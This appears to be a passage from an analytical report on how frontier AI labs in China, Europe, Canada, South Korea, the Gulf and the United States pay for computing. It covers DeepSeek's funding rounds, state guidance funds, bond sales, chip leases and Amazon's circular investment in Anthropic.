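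The two rounds add up to about 156 billion yuan, or $23 billion. Under the rule used for Larkfield, DeepSeek could spend a quarter of that, or nearly $6 billion, each year. Its sales add only about $0.4 billion a year, based on a run rate of $0.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 83% on paid access to its models, cited in the 虎嗅网 summary. The $6 billion has to cover salaries as well as computing, but it is still slightly more than OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and about a quarter of what OpenAI is spending in 2026.

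DeepSeek is also preparing to list in Shanghai, perhaps in 2027, which could bring in more.

### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

The leaked notes contain Liang's answers to investors during a four-hour meeting in May. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out that DeepSeek has not confirmed the notes are genuine, but they probably are. People who attended the meeting told Bloomberg that Liang had called his team "a group of very ordinary people", and the notes include the same remark. His anger at the leak also suggests that the words were his.

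Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint and said the gap with the United States was in resources rather than know-how, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, the family that includes the H100, and bought any more it could find at a reasonable price. He said Chinese chips worked well enough with DeepSeek's software, but factories couldn't produce enough of them.

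Renting 20,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $350 million. DeepSeek could rent more than sixteen times as many with its new money.

凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) also quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek was catching up with the Americans using about a twentieth of their computing. That doesn't match his chip count, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 87 times DeepSeek's 20,000. He may have meant the computing for a single model, or only the part of a rival's computing that goes to research.

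Liang estimated that DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips for a very large model. He did not explain the calculation. Google pays SpaceX about $100,000 a year for each of the newer Nvidia chips it rents, and at that price 50,000 chips would cost $5 billion a year. DeepSeek could not have paid that when Liang spoke in May. After its second funding round, it could just barely afford the chips if anyone were allowed to supply them.

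### How much state money reaches the labs

The Chinese state invests in technology mainly through government guidance funds, which are meant to draw private money into industries the state wants to develop. By the end of 2024 these funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) of committed capital, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That sum greatly overstates the money available for AI, because it is what backers have promised over two decades, not what they have paid in, and it covers every favoured industry and some infrastructure. Between 2000 and 2023, nearly a quarter of the funds' investment went to companies related to AI, a category much wider than frontier labs.

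The money also passes from a national fund to regional funds, and then to smaller funds that private investors often manage. Local officials want factories and jobs in their area within a few years. More than 80% of Chinese venture deals let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a listing date. Those terms are a poor fit for a lab that may need years of research before it makes a profit.

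| Fund or plan | Billion yuan | US$ billion | Main purpose |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| National chip fund, three rounds since 2014 | 687 | 102 | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| National AI fund, 2025 | 60 | 9 | Young companies across the AI industry |
| National venture fund, 2025 | 100 | 15 | Start-ups in chips, quantum technology, medicine, AI and other fields |
| Data-centre network, proposed over five years | 2,000 | 299 | Computing centres, mostly run by state telecom companies |

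The data-centre plan was at an early stage in June and may change, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*, which cites a Bloomberg report. The 2 trillion yuan would come from government bonds, state funds, bank loans and private investors, so not all of it would be state money. The plan doesn't include spending by private companies such as Alibaba.

Local governments also subsidise computing, for example with vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented chips. The total value of these vouchers is unclear. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) counts subsidised computing among the policies likely to speed up Chinese AI, but criticises the state for allocating chips inefficiently. State banks have begun to offer "token loans" based on how much a company uses AI models, but these are usually only several million yuan each, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese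 banks launch token loans to fund AI firms* (2026). A loan of that size would cover the rent on 20,000 H100s for less than a day.

State money has gone mostly to hardware. Since 2023, government funds have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, mostly state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Private investors have provided most of the money for models. Lenders can accept chips and servers as collateral more easily than researchers' ideas, and the state gives priority to technology that foreign governments can cut off.

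DeepSeek is a useful test of how much state money a Chinese AI company can draw on, because the state has strong reasons to support it. The national AI fund invested about 980 million yuan ($146 million) in DeepSeek's first round, which was 2% of the round and less than 2% of the fund. State involvement grew in the second round, when China Mobile and China Telecom invested, but the amounts they contributed are not public.

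A quarter of the national AI fund's 60 billion yuan would be 15 billion yuan, far more than the fund has given DeepSeek. If frontier labs received that amount and spent it all on research compute over four years, together they would have an extra $560 million a year. The 15 billion yuan would be less than 2% of the three national funds' total. The state's indirect help could be worth much more, since labs benefit if the chip fund makes Chinese chips cheaper or more plentiful.

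### Is money or computing the tighter limit?

Logan Wright, who wrote the Rhodium report with Endeavour Tian, told the New York Times that financing "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run, as Stan reports. He argued in September that the groups can't keep spending more than they earn while their older businesses slow down, and that the labs depend on a strong stock market. The groups' cash flow has worsened further since then. By November, China's STAR 50 index of technology shares had fallen 43% from its level in late July.

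Liang's answer to investors, however, suggests that a shortage of money is not what holds Chinese AI companies back, and so does Tencent's experience. Tencent's capex fell gradually in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, though it had plenty of cash. Once supplies improved in 2026, it spent more in the third quarter than in all of 2025. In November, Tencent and Alibaba both warned that new American restrictions would slow their growth in AI. Wang, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, also thinks that funding is not the constraint.

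DeepSeek doubled its second funding round while share prices were falling, but investors may be making an exception for China's best-known lab. Z.ai and MiniMax have no founder with $3 billion to put in, and new shares now bring them far less than in June.

Liang has also said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." At American levels of spending, this supports Wright. If chips were unlimited, DeepSeek could spend its $23 billion in less than a year at OpenAI's current rate, and it has no business that could replace the money. But at the scale DeepSeek can reach today, it would run out of chips before it ran out of money.

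## What can labs in other countries draw on?

The best-funded labs outside the United States and China could pay for any final training run with a published cost estimate, but they could not match the roughly $25 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend on research compute. Cohere in Canada is raising up to $5 billion, Mistral in France raised about $3.5 billion in September 2026, and South Korea plans to put about $3.5 billion into a national frontier model. Investors in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Tokyo have far more, but much of their AI money has gone to American labs.

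Unless another rate is given, conversions use 1,350 won, 1.4 Canadian dollars or 3.75 Saudi riyals to the US dollar, and $1.15 to the euro. The euro rate is the one implied by press reports of a Mistral loan.

### Mistral's chips and cash

Mistral develops open-weight models and rents computing to businesses. It raised €3 billion in a September funding round at a valuation of more than €21 billion ($24 billion), according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round. Some of the money was public, with investors including the French state bank Bpifrance, the state of Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Union helped to set up. Mistral plans to spend the money on computing for training, but also on infrastructure and expansion abroad.

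Sales have added little so far. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* put Mistral's revenue run rate at just over $400 million in February 2026. Mistral hoped to reach $1 billion by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Anthropic's run rate rose by ten times that amount in October.

Mistral has also borrowed €723 million ($830 million) from seven banks to put 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips in a data centre near Paris, or about $60,000 per chip. The chips can both train models and run them for customers, although IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* (2026) contrasts the purchase with paying to train another model. The site is meant for training as well as inference, according to Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure*, and The Decoder reports that Mistral's chips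 serve customers by day and train models at night.

If each GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s, like the newer chips that Google rents from SpaceX, the site has about 35,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than DeepSeek's founder said his company had in May, but only 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Mistral's plans would cost far more than it has. With Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, it wants to build a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France before 2030. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $53 billion, fifteen times what Mistral raised in September.

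### Cohere's unfinished round

Cohere sells AI to governments and regulated industries such as banking. On October 29, Cohere (2026) announced the first part of a funding round with a target of C$7 billion ($5.0 billion), three times the total it had raised before. A spokesperson said investors had committed most of the target, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*.

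The Canadian government will pay its C$1.6 billion ($1.1 billion) in stages, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that "jobs and revenue targets are key". Cohere in turn has promised to invest C$1.7 billion ($1.2 billion) in Canadian computing by 2030, roughly $300 million a year. Some of that computing will serve customers instead of training models.

The round would value Cohere at about $25.5 billion, while investors reportedly valued DeepSeek at about $92 billion. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the round would make it the largest AI company outside the United States, but by valuation that is true only if Chinese companies are excluded.

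Cohere is also absorbing Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best hope for a frontier lab. In late 2023, Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million, but part of it was research, business and licensing commitments, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Within a year, the company had stopped trying to build ever-larger language models, and its founder argued that a purely European model was no longer a viable business.

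### South Korea's two programmes

In June 2025, South Korea started a competition to build a national model that performs about 95% as well as the world's best. The government lends chips to the teams and eliminates some teams at each stage. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain. The government cut the start-up Motif in August despite its strong benchmark results, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Each of the two finalists is due to have the use of 1,000 chips throughout 2027.

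The government then decided that this was too small. Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, said the gap had widened since April, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports. The government will keep the competition, but it has added a separate frontier programme with a proposed budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, lists the main items:

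| Item in the 2027 proposal | Billion won | US$ million |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 chips of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin class | 3,850 | 2,852 |
| Training data, about 1 trillion tokens | 800 | 593 |
| Training for AI specialists | 25 | 19 |

That comes to $285,000 per chip, nearly five times what Mistral borrowed for each of its chips. Vera Rubin chips are newer and presumably more expensive, but the sum probably also covers servers, a building or several years of running costs.

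South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on December 2, which includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). No developer has received any of this money yet. The science ministry could choose a developer as early as February and start the programme in March, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*.

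The Korean government will invest $3.5 billion in a frontier AI project by buying shares instead of giving grants, and companies must match its investment with private money (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). If they match it one for one, the project will have about $7.0 billion. Large industrial groups such as LG and SK could contribute, but so far the private money is only required, not committed.

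The programme is a small part of the 21.3 trillion won ($15.8 billion) that President Lee Jae Myung announced for AI and semiconductors in 2027. Most of that is for areas such as chipmaking, data centres and robotics, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. The science ministry also plans to spend 250 billion won ($185 million) on inference for free chatbots and other public AI services, including rent for about 2,000 chips.

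### Public schemes in Europe, Japan and India

The European Union's InvestAI is the largest public announcement outside the two leading countries. In February 2025, the European Commission said InvestAI would mobilise €200 billion ($230 billion), of which private investors had already pledged €150 billion. Only €20 billion ($23 billion) was for AI gigafactories, large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is close to what OpenAI spends on research compute in a year, but it would be spread over several years and several centres, which many companies and researchers would share.

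Other governments have announced much smaller sums:

- Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million ($650 million at $1.30 to the pound).
- Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to give about 1 trillion yen over five years ($6.5 billion at 155 yen to the dollar) to a new company that would build a domestic model.
- India approved 104 billion rupees over five years in March 2024 ($1.25 billion at 83 rupees to the dollar), for skills, data and start-ups as well as computing.

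Japan's plan comes to $1.3 billion a year, about a twentieth of OpenAI's or Anthropic's spending on research compute. India's comes to $250 million a year, about what Z.ai spent, and the government divides it among many recipients. Sarvam, a leading Indian lab, was promised about 4,000 H100 chips for six months in 2025. Renting them at $2 an hour each would have cost $35 million.

### The Gulf has capital but no frontier lab

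Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), has about $900 billion. In May 2025 it founded Humain, which builds data centres and AI models. The state oil company Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Humain's Arabic model, Allam, has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), while Mistral's largest model has 675 billion.

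Humain's money goes mostly into infrastructure. In November it arranged up to $667 million in loans, with $293 million for chips and $373 million for substations and grid connections, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. It wants 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, which would cost $114 billion at Epoch AI's price of about $38 billion per gigawatt. That is more than forty times what Aramco paid.

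Much of this capacity may never be used to train a Saudi model. Humain announced 84 megawatts of new computing in October, and 50 of them are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

The PIF can't pay for everything either. An adviser quoted in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) said the PIF has told its companies to rely on it less. Humain is therefore preparing to sell shares to the public and wants outside investors for a $2.5 billion data-centre fund. The consultant Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM that, on a cautious reading, Humain may be struggling to attract private money. In that case, Aramco's purchase only moved the risk from one state institution to another.

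Abu Dhabi has more money ready to invest in AI. MGX raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest AI funds ever, and aims for more than $100 billion in assets (Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*). Half of the $49 billion would pay for a year of research compute at OpenAI or Anthropic. But MGX invests in every part of the AI industry, and state-backed Gulf investors are already among the main backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Al Bayan's *«بلومبرغ»: الإمارات تستثمر بقوة في مراكز البيانات*, which cites Bloomberg.

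SoftBank, Japan's largest AI investor, has made a similar choice, committing $30 billion of its own money to OpenAI in 2025 and another $30 billion in early 2026. Sakana AI, one of Japan's best-known labs, raised about $130 million in November 2025, less than a four-hundredth of SoftBank's $60 billion total.

### Which country does the money belong to?

Once investors have put money into a lab, it makes sense to count it towards the lab's country, because the lab decides how to spend it. An investor with a small stake gets a share of any future profit but usually can't order the lab to train a model or hand one over. Counting SoftBank's $60 billion as Japanese funding for frontier training would also count it twice, since it is already part of what OpenAI can spend.

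The same rule helps countries whose labs attract foreign money. Mistral's last two rounds had a Korean and a Dutch lead investor, and Cohere's lead investor is the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. (The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML paid €1.3 billion for roughly 11% of Mistral, at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, so Techzine is wrong to call it the majority shareholder.) Counting by the investor's country would credit South Korea with part of France's leading lab. Britain gets no credit for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but depends on Alphabet's money and chips.

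Money invested in foreign labs can still benefit the investor's own country. SoftBank, for example, could sell its OpenAI shares and spend the proceeds on a Japanese lab. Investors can also set conditions. Humain says its planned $10 billion venture fund will back only companies that promise to use Saudi data centres or hire staff in Saudi Arabia. Funds such as MGX could also put money they have raised but not yet invested into a lab at home.

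G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, may soon make the rule harder to apply. The United States lets it buy the most advanced chips without a licence, but that permission ends in April 2027 unless the American government renews it or G42 becomes an American company, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Export-control experts don't know what becoming an American company would require. G42 might have to register in an American state or sell a majority stake, which it has reportedly discussed. After such a sale, its spending would count as American even if its buildings and many of its investors stayed in Abu Dhabi.

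### Could any of them pay for frontier training?

Mistral, Cohere and the Korean project could each pay for a final training run like Grok 4's, which cost an estimated $490 million. So some labs outside the United States and China can afford frontier training, if "training" means one such run. But a lab also has to pay for experiments, and OpenAI's final runs used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024.

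The table compares each developer's latest funding with the $25 billion that a leading American lab spends on research compute in a year. The last column shows the funding spread over four years.

| Developer | New money, US$ billion | Share of $25 billion if spent in one year | Share if spread over four years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| South Korea's frontier project, if companies match the state one for one | 7.0 | 28% | 7% |
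| Cohere, if it reaches its target | 5.0 | 20% | 5% |
| Mistral, September share sale | 3.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Humain, cash from Aramco | 2.6 | 11% | 3% |

Sales and older savings would add to these amounts, but salaries and the cost of serving customers would probably reduce them by more. The Korean project has the largest budget, at $7.0 billion, which is more than OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Even that could now pay for little more than a quarter of a leading lab's research compute, and only for one year.

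The claim is weaker for countries than for labs. Spending $25 billion a year would take less than 3% of the PIF's assets annually. Saudi Arabia could find the money if its rulers cared enough, though it would still need American chips and experienced researchers. It would also have to keep increasing its spending. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028, and at that rate MGX's $49 billion would last about five months.

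#### Pooling public money

South Korea's frontier programme is a test of whether a country can catch up by concentrating its resources. Ryu said companies in the competition told the government they would need this approach to compete at the frontier. One project would get 10,000 new chips, instead of 1,000 under the old plan. But even if each new chip matched ten H100s, the project would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a seventeenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

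President Lee promised "world-leading performance", but Nam reports that the aim is to compete with the best Chinese open-weight models. The second goal is much more realistic, because MiniMax and Z.ai each built well-known open-weight models while spending less than $250 million a year on research compute.

The money could also be spread thinly. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that in October there was still no plan for distributing the chips. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for the same datasets, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

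#### Specialised models

A lab can avoid the most expensive competition by building models for particular customers. Cohere does this for companies and governments that want control over their data, and its annual recurring revenue grew 165% in the year to September 2026. Germany plans to give such systems priority in public purchasing.

These customers are paying partly for independence from American suppliers, so they may accept a somewhat weaker model. Selling to them is a reasonable business, but it doesn't pay for frontier research. Discussing his own country's plans, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University warned that users may prefer a successful frontier model to the national one. Cohere faces the same risk whenever an American lab offers a much better model on terms that a bank or ministry can accept.

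#### Building on open-weight models

The cheapest option is to download a strong open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and pay only for further training. Labs that start from scratch can still draw on published methods. The chips promised to Sarvam would have provided about 17.5 million chip-hours in six months, about six times the total DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run.

Building on another company's published model can bring a lab close to the frontier for tens of millions of dollars, but it is unlikely to put the lab in front. If the lab discovers a better training method, richer rivals can copy it and use it with far more computing power. The lab also relies on the other company to keep publishing its best models, and Moonshot, for example, could decide not to release its next one.

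## How much more can be raised from investors, lenders and suppliers?

The largest American technology groups can still borrow tens of billions of dollars at a time, but by autumn 2026 smaller companies that build data centres were paying more to borrow. The labs rent most of their computing, so they depend on how much the companies they rent from can borrow. The labs also sell shares, lease chips and take money from their suppliers.

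### Share sales

A company that sells shares never has to repay the money, but its owners give up part of the company. In November 2026, Anthropic received $117.6 billion for about 11% of its shares. If investors had paid half as much per share, Anthropic would have had to sell about 19% to raise the same sum. A fall in share prices therefore makes raising money this way more expensive, even if the company's business is doing well.

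The European Central Bank (ECB) estimates that stock-market listings in the United States will raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. SpaceX and Anthropic account for about four-fifths of the 2026 total, so the total is a poor guide to what a third company could raise. The ECB notes that waves of listings have often come near market peaks. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has filed to list its shares, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it won't list this year.

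### Corporate bonds

A bond is a loan that a company divides among many investors, who receive interest and get their money back on a fixed date. In March 2026, Amazon raised about $37 billion from bonds in the United States and another €14.5 billion ($16.8 billion) in Europe, according to CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026). Orders for the American bonds reached $126 billion, more than three times what Amazon sold. Investors lend to the groups readily because advertising, shopping and cloud income can repay them. (Chinese groups rely more on bank loans and new shares.)

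The table shows how quickly bond sales by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have grown.

| Year | US$ billion | Evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| 2020–2024, yearly average | 28 | Bank of America, US bonds only |
| 2025 | 121 | Bank of America, US bonds only |
| 2026, as forecast in January | 140 | Bank of America |
| 2026, as forecast in March | 175 | Bank of America |
| 2026, as estimated in November | over 305 | Bank of England |
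| 2027, as forecast in January | 140, possibly over 300 | Bank of America |

The Bank of England's figure may cover slightly different companies and bonds, but borrowing in 2026 is clearly about twice what Bank of America expected in January. Bank of America's forecast for 2027, reported in Finance News Network's *AI Boom Fuels Corporate Bond Issuance Surge*, dates from the same month and is probably too low as well.

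In a newer forecast, Morgan Stanley expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend $700 billion on capex in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). The groups' operating cash flow barely covered their capex in the first half of 2026, so these four will probably bring in around $700 billion this year. If that grew by 29% in 2027, as Amazon's operating cash flow did in the year to September, it would reach about $900 billion, and the four would have to find another $100 billion or so from lenders, shareholders or savings.

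Interest is not yet much of a burden. Alphabet's debt rose from $23.6 billion to $98 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Barchart's *Google Piles On Off-Balance-Sheet Risk to Fuel Its AI Chip Push*. Interest on $98 billion would be $4.3 billion a year at 4.4%, roughly the rate the big companies pay on long-term bonds, while Alphabet's operating cash flow was about $185 billion.

The five groups account for less than half of all borrowing for AI. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). In June, Morgan Stanley forecast $570 billion for the whole year. Part of the gap between that forecast and the Federal Reserve's count comes from definitions. For example, the Federal Reserve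 includes only some of the securities that companies sell privately to large investors.

### Borrowing through a separate company

A group that wants a data centre can also get another company to borrow for it. The group signs a long lease before the data centre is built. The other company shows the lease to lenders, borrows the cost of construction and repays the loan from the rent. The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) compares this to the way developers in Ireland pay for apartment buildings. Sometimes the borrower is a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one project. Meta used one to finance a $30 billion data centre, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants take on record debt to finance the AI race*.

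Much of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. In late 2025, Morgan Stanley projected that the industry would need $800 billion from private lenders over two years.

Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only once it can use the building. Until then, the lease appears in the notes to the accounts. Meta has disclosed about $347 billion of leases that have not yet begun, according to The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*. That is more than two and a half years of Meta's operating cash flow at its third-quarter rate.

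A group can also help a weaker company borrow by guaranteeing its rent. The cloud company Fluidstack leases data centres, fills them with Google's chips and rents the computing to Anthropic. If the tenants in such deals stop paying for the buildings, Google has to cover up to $43.8 billion, Barchart reports, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier. Alphabet records a liability of only $815 million for these guarantees because it expects to pay little. The guarantees make loans for the buildings cheaper, which makes more computing available to Anthropic, but they aren't counted in the money it has raised.

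#### Leasing chips

Chip leases work similarly. A special-purpose company has borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could sell the chips or lease them to someone else, and Broadcom would have to make up much of any shortfall. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, but that may include a second, $36 billion deal that Forkast describes as preliminary.

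These loans are risky because chips age quickly. The ECB warns that much of the debt for AI will outlast the useful life of the equipment it pays for. If a new generation of chips made Anthropic's leased ones nearly worthless after three years, Anthropic would still owe rent on them. If it couldn't pay, Broadcom and the lenders would have little of value to sell.

### A circular deal, step by step

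Cloud companies and chipmakers have invested more than $100 billion in AI labs and cloud start-ups, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech quoted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026). Barr calls this "circular financing" because the smaller companies use the money to rent or buy chips from their investors.

In April 2026, Amazon agreed to put up to $25 billion more into Anthropic, with $5 billion upfront and the rest depending on milestones, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Its filing gives a minimum of $110 billion, or $11 billion a year. The first $5 billion can go round like this:

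1. Amazon pays Anthropic $5 billion in return for a stake in the company.
2. Anthropic pays the $5 billion back to Amazon for computing. At $11 billion a year, this takes between five and six months.
3. Amazon reports $5 billion of revenue. If it earns its usual cloud margin of 39%, the computing costs it about $3 billion to supply, and it reports about $2 billion of profit.
4. Anthropic reports $5 billion of computing expenses and has no more cash than it started with.

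Anthropic has used more than five months of computing from Amazon and, in effect, paid for it with a stake in itself priced at $5 billion. The computing cost Amazon $3 billion to provide.

The later payments may be loans. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's latest quarterly report describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing to Anthropic. If this facility is the milestone money, Anthropic would have to repay some of the $25 billion.

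A circular deal adds capacity when the lab gets chips it could not otherwise have paid for, or when the supplier builds a data centre it would not otherwise have built. Amazon's earlier investments in Anthropic, which totalled $8 billion between 2023 and 2025, probably added capacity, because Anthropic was then spending more on computing than it earned.

The same deal adds little if Anthropic would have bought the computing anyway with money from other investors. But Amazon's revenue and the total Anthropic has raised still each rise by $5 billion, so adding them together would count the same money twice. If the new investment values Anthropic more highly than the last one did, Amazon can also report a gain on the stake it already owned.

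One way to tell real growth from inflated figures is to check who pays the part of the bill that suppliers' investments don't cover. Even the full $25 billion would cover less than a quarter of the $110 billion Anthropic has promised Amazon, and the other $85 billion has to come from customers or other investors. Barr argues that the smaller companies will eventually have to replace their suppliers' money with revenue from customers. Anthropic's sales already cover its computing bill, so its spending no longer depends on suppliers' investments, while OpenAI is further from that point.

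A supplier can also sell bonds and invest the money in a lab that might struggle to sell bonds itself. RTTNews' *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast* (2026) links Amazon's $54 billion bond sale in March to its investment in OpenAI. Amazon has to repay the bondholders whether or not OpenAI succeeds.

### What the labs have promised to spend

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and about half of the total is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic also has deals worth $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed dollar commitments, according to Mint.

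These promises bind Anthropic more firmly with some suppliers than with others. The table groups the contracts that Tom's Hardware found in Anthropic's October filing. They add up to about $800 billion rather than the $900.9 billion given earlier, because that figure comes from a later filing and the two totals don't cover exactly the same deals.

| Supplier | US$ billion | How Anthropic could stop paying |
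|---|---:|---|
| Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 431 | Almost only if the supplier breaks the contract |
| Google and others, for chips in 2028–2031 | 125–150 | Owes money only as capacity becomes available |
| SpaceXAI | up to 121 | With 90 days' notice, once the initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Nscale | up to 45 | Owes money only for capacity it has received and accepted |
| Lambda | 41 | Either side can end $35 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a site in time |
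| AMD | over 20 | No fixed dollar commitment |

Anthropic can avoid little of the $431 billion in the first row, which is far more than its $250 billion in cash. The SpaceXAI contract is the easiest large contract to leave. It has grown from $1.25 billion a month in May to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December. Cancelling it would save about $37 billion a year, but Anthropic would lose the chips, and it already has too few to serve its customers.

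OpenAI's planned spending total is weak evidence of what it will actually spend. Plans are easier to change than contracts, and this one has changed by hundreds of billions of dollars within months. In late 2025, Altman was defending plans for $1.4 trillion. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, though Stan (2026) notes that this figure may not have included all infrastructure. A July 2026 presentation puts spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If about $50 billion of that falls in 2026, spending would average about $200 billion a year over the other four years.

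Part of OpenAI's plan rests on contracts, including one with Oracle for $300 billion. Cloud companies can use such contracts as collateral for loans, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*. If OpenAI cut its order, Oracle would still owe its lenders, so it would have a strong reason to hold OpenAI to the contract.

OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion in cash over the five years, less than the $305 billion it projected in May, even though its computing plan has grown since February. Stan explains that partners are paying for much of the construction. OpenAI doesn't have to raise that money, but it will pay for the buildings later through rent.

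A large commitment is evidence that a lab expects to grow and that its suppliers expect it to as well. It also commits the lab to spending money it has not yet earned in a particular way. If Anthropic's researchers found a way to get the same results with half the computing, the company would still owe the $431 billion. It could use the spare chips for more experiments, but it couldn't spend the money on salaries or on better chips from another supplier.

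The large groups have made similar promises. The Federal Reserve estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle will have about $800 billion of debt by the end of 2026. They also have more than $1 trillion in leases that have not begun, and more than $2 trillion in guarantees, which they will pay only if other companies default, and contracts, which they must pay whether or not they use the capacity. This $3 trillion is a maximum, spread over many years. The ECB's total of $4.5 trillion, which also includes Anthropic, probably counts some computing twice, since Anthropic's payments to Google and Google's leases on data centres can be for the same chips.

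### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Share prices fell sharply in autumn 2026 as investors worried about AI companies' prospects. In one week in November, companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value before partly recovering, according to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (2026). Doubts about AI spending explain only part of the fall. Nvidia's shares led it, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down on November 12 for reasons unrelated to AI demand.

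On November 26, the Bank of England warned that financing for AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank still considered share prices "stretched" after their fall. But the Bank found that the damage to other markets had been limited. Major share indices had fallen by only about 4% to 6% over three months, according to an earlier version of the Reuters story.

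Anthropic went public while investors were selling other AI shares. It had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but found enough demand to charge $83, and on the first day of trading the shares traded at $111.50, about 34% more, according to Asianet Newsable. At that price, the 956 million shares in the main sale would have brought in $27 billion more. A first-day price tends to overstate demand, because only some of the shares change hands. Even so, investors were willing to put far more into this leading lab than it raised.

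Some lenders also grew reluctant to lend more to AI companies after the fall, and some companies shelved planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. Barr said that the cost of capital had risen significantly in recent months for companies with weaker credit. Even the large groups now pay more to borrow than other companies with the same credit ratings, especially on long-term bonds, according to the ECB.

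### Is there plenty of capital left?

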